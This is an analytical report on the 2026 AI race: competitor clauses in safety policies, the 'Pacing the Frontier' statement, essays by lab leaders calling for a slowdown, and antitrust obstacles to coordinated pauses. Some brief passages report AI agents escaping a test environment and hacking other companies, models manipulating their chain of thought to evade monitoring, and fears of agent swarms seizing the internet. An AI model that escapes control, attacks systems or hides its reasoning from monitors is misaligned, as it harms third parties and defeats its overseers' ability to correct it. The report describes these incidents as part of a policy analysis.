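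Whether the argument is sound depends on how attackers behave. If they all go straight to the weakest model, half of their requests get through as soon as A lapses, and B's and C's later changes don't raise that share. If they divide equally between the companies and stay with the model they know, 17% of requests get through after A's lapse, 24% after B's change and 30% after C's. B and C can each call their own change small, but together the two changes add almost as much danger as A's lapse did.

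Company A might also repair its filter a month later, leaving companies B and C with the weakest models. OpenAI has committed to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges, but the clause as announced sets no deadline for restoring a safeguard.

If C instead follows Anthropic's current policy, it would plan to keep its filter at 99%, because Anthropic's existing protections against biological weapons do not depend on rivals. But if A is also close to building a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe, C no longer has to delay its own. This is true even if B stays careful, because the promise to delay applies only if all close competitors are safe.

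### The promise meets its first test

Anthropic may already have reached the point at which its promise to delay matters. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. One way to meet this threshold is for AI capabilities to improve, or for Anthropic to expect them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the safety document for its newest model, dated 9 November, it said that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

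METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

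The policy uses this threshold to define a highly capable model. Even if Anthropic is about to build one, its promise to delay does not seem to apply. Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will build one soon, since OpenAI's best public model is level with its own. There is also no public sign that Anthropic has strong evidence of every close rival's safety. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

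On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). In an essay published the same day, Amodei called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The competitor provisions in Anthropic's policy allow such decisions, but they would also allow it to reverse the pause without breaking the policy.

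### Honest realism or a way to pass on a lapse

Defenders of competitor clauses can argue that the clauses make companies more honest, because a promise to stop even if competitors don't is worth little if the company would abandon it under pressure, and the public is better off knowing that in advance. The research organisation GovAI describes coming round to this view in its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It reacted negatively at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. After a closer look it became more positive, because the new risk reports and published safety goals made the company more transparent, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

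A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards after a rival does can discourage the rival from relaxing first. In the two-company prisoner's dilemma, a company that speeds up gains only until its rival does the same, and then both are worse off than if they had stayed careful. A company that was sure its rival would follow quickly would have no reason to go first. But OpenAI did not write its clause as a threat, and it promised to remain more protective than the rival, which would leave the rival with some of its advantage.

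The case against the clauses is that they let the least careful company weaken everyone else's policy. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's update as an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The 2025 footnote makes it less clear that Anthropic broke a promise, but Anthropic replaced the policy without using the footnote, before any rival had done what it described.

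Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for misuse, because an attacker who can get dangerous help from one model gains little from a second. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger from the first. In Gan's model, too, one company slowing down alone made a catastrophe less likely. To conclude that stopping alone makes the world less safe, Anthropic has to assume that its safety research and its influence on others reduce risk by more than stopping would, which is the same argument it was founded on.

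In an interview for Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark said it was the companies' own fault "that we have the race condition in the first place", because they had stalled regulation for years. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he argued, the race might not have escalated. A law would remove the problem that the clauses address, since one company would not have to watch what another did. Both of Anthropic's policies reflect this by tying the use of the argument about competitors to lobbying for regulation.

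### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon and OpenAI steps in

Within days of the February revision, Anthropic held to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a dispute with the American military. The Pentagon responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. According to Altman, its agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including autonomous weapons. Axios reports that critics replied that the terms left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. The two companies' accounts leave unclear why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI the limits it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Either OpenAI's limits were looser in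 practice, or the dispute was partly about who gets to set the limits.

If OpenAI's limits were looser, Anthropic's refusal changed the supplier but did little to restrain the military. If OpenAI's limits were equally strict, the refusal may have helped set a standard that the next company felt it had to match, which is how Amodei expects a race to the top to work. Either way, the Pentagon had another frontier model within hours, so Anthropic could not have kept the technology from it for long.

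The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning of the policy Anthropic had just adopted, that a careful company achieves little by holding back alone when others will carry on. Anthropic did hold back alone, and a competitor took its place at once. One difference is that Anthropic was refusing to take part in something it thought wrong, which does not depend on whether someone else will do it. Refusing also cost Anthropic far less, and won it more customers, than pausing a frontier model would have. The contract was small beside the company's revenue, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days.

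## June to September 2026: employees name the race and four leaders endorse slowing down

In February 2026 Anthropic made its promises to delay dangerous models conditional on what its rivals did. On 4 June it asked for a system that would let all the companies slow down together. A hundred days later the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed slower development. By then more than a thousand employees of competing companies had described the pressure that keeps any one company from slowing down alone, and they had done so more clearly than most of the leaders.

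### Anthropic asks for a way to pause

Anthropic made its request at the end of *When AI builds itself*, a long article on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. People still chose most of the research goals. If AI took over that work too, small faults in today's models could grow as each model built the next, until people lost control.

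Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They wrote that if developers could reliably check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier did the same. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, no frontier company had explicitly called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism before.

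The slowdown is conditional, and its conditions would be hard to meet. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer who carried on in secret "could inherit the lead". Someone would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark promised research and meetings on these problems. But they did not propose a penalty for cheating, and the temptation they described is that of a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to match the others holds only if cheating is penalized.

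They also wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would "change who the front-runner is" and achieve much less than a joint pause. Anthropic acknowledged that it was free to stop. The article briefly names the race when it describes companies making hard safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures", and it does not exempt Anthropic. Clark is a co-founder, but Amodei did not co-write the article.

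Some readers suspected a commercial motive straight away. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) said it would be "pretty convenient" if competitors paused while Anthropic had billions of dollars coming in. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, complained of a "hype train".

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who does not want to slow AI down, suggested a test, which Willison reproduced on 10 June. The lab with the top-ranked model would stop using it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could use it freely. Howard thought the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but he was wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Still, a leading lab could stop using its own model for this research without a treaty or inspectors. Anthropic was doing the opposite by handing more and more of its research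 to Claude.

### The employees' statement

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

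*Pacing the Frontier* asks the American government to back an international project that would build the technical tools and institutions for pacing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

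A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total rose to 1,171 on 29 July, 1,324 by 2 August (by Willison's count) and 1,386 by 19 September. More than four-fifths had signed on the first day, and the events of September added very few. Because almost half of the first day's signers worked for Anthropic, the statement represents the industry less broadly than its subtitle, "employees of frontier AI companies", suggests.

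But the signers were unusually senior. Amodei signed with his co-founders Clark, Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Zhao and Song of Meta. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever are near the top of September's list but were not near the top of the first day's. Sutskever had wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage" for OpenAI in 2017 and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. He said that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

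Amodei was the only head of a big American AI company among the prominent signers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a post in which Anthropic said it supported the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the text. The petition says that each company is under pressure not to slow down, which is more than Altman said about competition in his own name that summer.

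Critics accused the signers of seeking regulatory capture, showing off their virtue and being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists these charges and adds that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could, in theory, stop on its own. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, defended the signers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that everyone he knew on the list was sincere, and that people looked for hidden motives partly because the plain meaning frightened them. His testimony is good evidence about his colleagues, but it does little to explain why their employers were content to see them sign.

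The experts Nolan consulted responded to the criticism that the industry could stop by itself. They said a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted neutral rules that bound all of them at once and someone to verify compliance. The same reasoning appears in the statement. It explains why no company would volunteer for a long slowdown, but not why none offered a short one.

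The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) blames competition more bluntly. Its author, who supported the petition but missed it because of a vacation, complains of two companies "driven by market competition" and by a need to pay their debts and justify their valuations. The petition doesn't mention debts or valuations, although much of the pressure on any company that wants to slow down comes from investors.

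### Altman and the need for pacing

The day after the petition appeared, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", which he thought was in everyone's interest. He also told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. According to Axios, he said the July breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

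Altman's reasons were about what the models could do. He did not say in either remark that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made AI more dangerous by trying to beat one another. He had written in a 2023 essay that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, so in one sense he was returning to an old position. His July 2026 remarks were vaguer than the essay. He no longer mentioned an agreement to limit computing power, and he did not say when pacing should start.

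Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) also places him on both sides of that week's argument over whether to restrict the most powerful models or spread them widely.

### What OpenAI's chief scientist wrote

Pachocki's essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (2026), is the frankest that anyone at OpenAI published about the race in these months. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

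OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company avoids training this reasoning directly, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable because models were learning to manipulate their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Much of the reasoning was also being mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. He expected progress to reach the limits of what developers could monitor with confidence.

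A company with this problem has an obvious reason to slow down, and Pachocki called racing forward at all costs "absurd". Yet he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw this as "the only way to remain at the frontier", and that he did not think the field should collectively accelerate the research greatly. As in the two-company game described earlier, a senior executive is saying that his company is doing what it takes to keep up, and that everyone might be better off if nobody did.

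Pachocki considered defence a strong reason to train smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems and stop rogue agents. But some of the danger OpenAI would be defending against comes from its competitors' models, and some of the danger they face comes from OpenAI's, so defence can justify a race as easily as caution. He warned that defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

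Pachocki wanted company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", a promise that does not depend on what rivals do but leaves OpenAI to judge what is needed.

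The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, on the same day the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved a result that carried a Millennium Prize. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes a debate inside the company about how far and how fast it could safely go.

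### Coxon resigns from Anthropic

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that "they are locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on this argument, and Coxon, a former employee, now gave it as the reason the company could not stop. He called this a hubristic gamble that a private company should not take.

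Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers spoke moderately to the press but expressed fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. His remark deserves some caution because he named nobody and had just broken with one of the companies he was describing, but it is a direct claim from someone who had worked inside both companies.

He was more hopeful about coordination than the tone of his post suggests. He thought the July breach had made agreements between American labs easier to reach. He worried more about a global race, and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

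Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the same day that "Jacob is correct here" and that people there really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade. Curi and colleagues quote him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In the words they quote, Hubinger confirmed the danger and the lack of a plan but did not address Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was racing, so his reply does not show that he agreed with the whole post.

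### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote most directly about competition in one line of the 3,800-word essay, where he said a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's other risks more acute. He spent much more space on two things that had changed his mind.

One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the other was the July breach. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with equally bad aims could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although he could have used the episode against his closest competitor, he wrote that less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had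 been its own.

He also explained why he had not asked for a slowdown sooner. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers more, so extra time would now be useful. This is a sensible reason for not backing a pause in 2023, but it does not explain why he said so little about rivalry between then and 2026, because an executive can warn that competition is dangerous without recommending a pause.

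Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits a team of outside experts. Besides checking its safety commitments, they report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs legal cover from governments.
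3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

The step involving evaluators is the only one that binds Anthropic regardless of what others do. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The later steps depend on them, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can see what the rival is doing internally.

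The second step is the first to limit speed, and in it Anthropic acts only with the others and only as far as America's lead over China allows. For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

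### Replies within nine hours

Musk replied first, quoting the essay on X about an hour after it appeared and writing, "Dario is right." *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also recalled his own warnings and repeated that AGI was a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Musk had signed the 2023 letter that asked every lab to pause for six months, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down.

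At 12.30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He was more concrete in an interview with Fortune released that day, saying that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His reasoning also suggests a pressure he did not spell out, since a listed company answers to shareholders who may want faster growth. Gibson reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development.

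Hassabis waited until 7 p.m. to respond to the essay, writing that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

The table applies the five questions to what each man published that day.

| | Amodei | Musk | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Other frontier companies; authoritarian states | None | None | None |
| Is the race a danger? | Yes, it makes other risks worse | Not stated; AGI itself is | Not stated | Not stated |
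| Own company included? | Yes, though indirectly | No | Perhaps, in "we" | No |
| Remedy | Evaluators, then joint limits on speed | Amodei's, without detail | Pacing | Amodei's direction, details to follow |
| Condition for acting | None for evaluators; agreement with others for limits | None stated | None stated | None stated |

On 12 September, only Amodei named the race. He had also signed the July statement, and in the essay he lists Anthropic's incidents alongside those of its competitors and asks for limits that would bind Anthropic.

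The other three endorsed a direction. Altman's "we" could mean OpenAI, the industry or humanity. Hassabis's short post understates his views, because in May he had told the Stanford audience that Google was caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and in July he had proposed that the labs might one day slow down together. Musk most clearly agreed without admitting anything. He had helped start one competitor because he distrusted Google and a second after falling out with the first, but he mentioned neither on the day he agreed with Amodei.

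Short posts leave little room for admissions, so the three leaders may have accepted more of the essay than they repeated. It is equally possible that each agreed with a different part of it. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without specifying which claims he meant.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei's line about commercial incentives ("Yes, absolutely") but disagreed with most of what followed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere. But he wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, whom Karpf trusts much less, had just postponed his company's listing.

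Karpf's best argument is that evaluators at Anthropic would lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have and would struggle to stay independent. Banks accept supervisors working alongside their staff because the law requires it and they may face heavy fines. Evaluators would depend on Anthropic if it paid them as well as its own staff, but would eventually apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth as much for similar work. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has only the authority over Anthropic that the company lets it keep.

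Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at the other frontier companies, and in June he had proposed letting a federal agency block dangerous models. Karpf therefore goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. But the objection about independence still holds, because Anthropic can choose its inspectors and end their access until a legislature acts.

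Karpf would rather regulators used the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Liability is suited to harms that have already happened to identifiable people. As Trout's analysis of insurance suggested, it is much less effective against a rare catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

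History gives some reason to doubt voluntary restraint. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, suggests that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, biologists did much to keep research on new DNA techniques from outrunning their understanding of the risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died.

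### Slowing down without the government

Late on the night of 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for Washington. He suspected regulatory capture and "an election-season psyop", with the midterm elections 51 days away.

The dare was effective because Anthropic had written in June that a lab could pause immediately, and Pachocki had promised that OpenAI would hold back by itself when necessary. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had just pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

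Altman responded within days. According to ABC News, he called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and said the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. His response addresses the complaint about waiting for Washington but not the dare itself, since a company can admit evaluators and do more safety work while improving its models as fast as before.

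Sacks had spent the same Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let China catch up, so by his own reasoning he was daring the companies to do something harmful. He seems to have wanted to expose them as insincere rather than to slow them down. A refusal would not have proved them insincere, because a person can honestly want everyone to slow down and still decline to go first. Each company in the prisoner's dilemma has that preference. Daring the companies to take a small step with little downside, such as a delay of a few weeks, would be a fairer test of their sincerity, because "we cannot do it alone" is a much weaker excuse for refusing.

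### What a leading company gains from a slowdown

The suspicion Anthropic faced in June returned in September as a more developed argument. A leading company has an interest in keeping all companies in their current positions. Suppose a follower needs one month to catch up with the leader. If every company halves its speed, the follower needs two months, and the leader sells the best model for twice as long. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage".

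This arithmetic works only if followers are catching up. If AI models speed up AI research, the leader's better model helps it build the next one sooner, and its lead may grow. A slowdown would then hurt the leader most. Amodei said this feedback had already begun, so it is odd to accuse him of simply protecting a lead. But a company could also fear that a rival would benefit from the feedback first, and Anthropic and OpenAI were so close that neither could be sure of staying ahead.

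The replies of 12 September are also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because Musk agreed even though he was behind. A company that is behind gains little from a freeze, so either the danger moved him or he did not expect agreeing to put him at a disadvantage. The second explanation is hard to rule out because two days later he forecast that Grok 5 might surpass everything.

The Conversation's article lists other benefits. The companies had spent enormous sums, and a slower pace could help them earn some of the money back. Voluntary restraint might also head off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. Berkowitz similarly thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. These motives are plausible and compatible with real fear, since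 a person who expects regulation will want to shape it whether or not he thinks it is needed.

The article's suggestion that safety could be a "convenient public reason" for a plateau in AI's performance is much less convincing, because AI was still improving. OpenAI had released a far stronger model nine days before Amodei's essay and announced its proof for a Millennium Prize problem four days before it.

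The article also warns that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could shut out smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. For small companies, the risk depends on which developers the rules cover. Amodei asked only frontier developers to admit evaluators, and his June plan exempted models below a computing threshold, so neither would apply to a start-up with a modest model. The warning is right about Chinese developers, because Amodei wants the export limits in order to hold them back.

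## Antitrust law and talk of slowing down together

Six days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace, four customers sued the companies over it, accusing them of breaking American antitrust law, which protects competition. Amodei had expected legal trouble of this kind. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei, in his September essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

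### When an agreement between rivals is illegal

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade", meaning those that limit how freely companies compete. Almost every business contract does that a little, so courts have read the law to ban only unreasonable restraints. Someone who sues under Section 1 has to prove that rivals made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

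A company that decides by itself to train its next model more slowly has not agreed to anything. Its rivals may notice and slow down too. Felstead explains that courts have declined to treat such silent matching as an antitrust violation.

If there was an agreement, judges use one of two tests. The plainest cartels, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means judges condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Judges examine most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

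Limiting output is on the first list because it hurts customers much as raising prices does. Suppose four AI companies each charge $20 a month and improve their models every three months for fear of losing subscribers. If they agree to release improvements every six months instead, a subscriber still pays $240 a year but gets two improvements rather than four.

It is less certain that a court would treat slower research as limited output. Judges sometimes decline to condemn an agreement automatically when they have little experience with its type, or when rivals must cooperate for the product to exist. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI companies could more easily argue that an agreement to slow research is unfamiliar to judges than that it is necessary, since they already sell their products without one.

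A safety standard usually leaves companies free to compete. For example, if several developers agree not to sell any model until it passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, each can still try to pass first. An agreement not to train larger models before next summer looks much more like a cartel, because even a developer that has solved the safety problem must wait. Companies can also use a safety standard to disguise a cartel, by choosing a test that only they can afford.

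Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court replied, in effect, that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful. The ruling is awkward for AI companies, because their best reason for slowing down together is that competition makes them less careful.

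### Four ways to pause

Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a pause, which he takes from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each version, developers stop work on certain models when a test finds a dangerous ability.

| Type of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
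| Agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if one company's model fails | Considerable, because they agree to limit output |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure by any of them | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies' defence |
| Legal requirement | A law makes every company pause | None |

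Amodei's embedded evaluators carry little antitrust risk as long as each company invites them separately to check its own promises. If the same evaluators also told every company to slow down whenever one had a problem, the arrangement would become more like the shared auditor. The joint limits on the rate of progress in the second step of his plan are riskier still, unless a law requires them.

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most other cooperation on safety, such as testing one another's models or reporting accidents. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Companies that cooperate this way still need to avoid discussing prices, product plans and release dates, because rivals can use such information to stop competing without making a formal agreement.

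### The customers' case

The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. They are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They sued on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

They say the companies made their deal largely in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied. They trace the deal to *Pacing the Frontier* and quote its line about "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The harm they claim is that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce".

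The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself for safety, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to a private agreement among the companies. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if its makers control safety through "private self-serving agreements". Both sides therefore consider AI dangerous, but they disagree about whether competition makes it more so.

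The legal theory is reasonable, since an actual contract to slow down would be close to the pausing agreement that Felstead considers risky. The evidence of such a contract is much weaker. In their replies, Musk, Altman and Hassabis mentioned no speed, date or penalty. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to describe facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before they can demand a company's internal documents. Showing that rivals behaved alike is not enough, and three public replies to an essay may not be either. Private messages between the companies could change that, if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see them.

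The July statement may not help the plaintiffs much either. Its signers were employees speaking for themselves, and they asked the government to act. Courts have long protected competitors who lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The line the plaintiffs quote also suggests that the companies were still competing hard in July.

It is also unclear what subscribers have lost. The supposed agreement was six days old when the plaintiffs sued, and Anthropic released a new top model on 9 November. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models, announced on 30 November, might be better evidence of harm, but not if Anthropic decided on it alone, because the plaintiffs say they accept that sort of slowdown.

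No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026, so the case appears to be at an early stage. It has already shown that customers can sue over talk of slowing down without waiting for the government to object. If they win an antitrust case, they can normally recover three times their losses.

### Who wants an exemption

Some members of Congress were working on a limited exemption before Amodei asked for one. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) says the bill builds on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and that it would cover loss of control as well as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks.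 Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Permission to share warnings would make a slowdown easier to discuss, but might not make it legal. Two companies could tell each other that their models had tried to escape from a test, but they would still risk violating antitrust law if they then agreed to stop training for three months. Amodei's "narrow waiver" for conversations has the same limit. By October, however, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'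 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Felstead suggests legal protection for companies that pause together if the pause responds to a specific danger, ends after a set time, and is open to outside review. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a project can limit any damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it probably wouldn't protect a pause.

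Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) do not favour an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Chamber, America's largest business lobby, asked them in November whether such a slowdown needed special protection. In the seven answers it highlights, four experts favour guidance from the antitrust agencies instead of an exemption. Two favour neither, and one of those would rather have the government regulate AI in advance. The remaining expert would consider an exemption, arguing that any explicit coordination needs either an exemption or guidance. The sample is small and informal, but the experts make a good historical point that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that keep out competitors.

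The experts who want guidance suggest that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, which is probably the quickest way to get some certainty. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also believes existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Felstead points out that guidance does not stop private plaintiffs. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented the September lawsuit, though it might have helped the companies defend themselves.

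Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks between companies until Washington provides better leadership. Altman gave their suspicion some support when he wrote, in response to Amodei, that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin. A company could also ask for permission it expects the government to refuse, and then blame the government for the race.

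In 2024, when Anthropic was a much smaller company with no lead to protect, it told a federal agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allows. Its concern may therefore be sincere, even if an exemption would now also be good for its business.

### What the antitrust agencies have said

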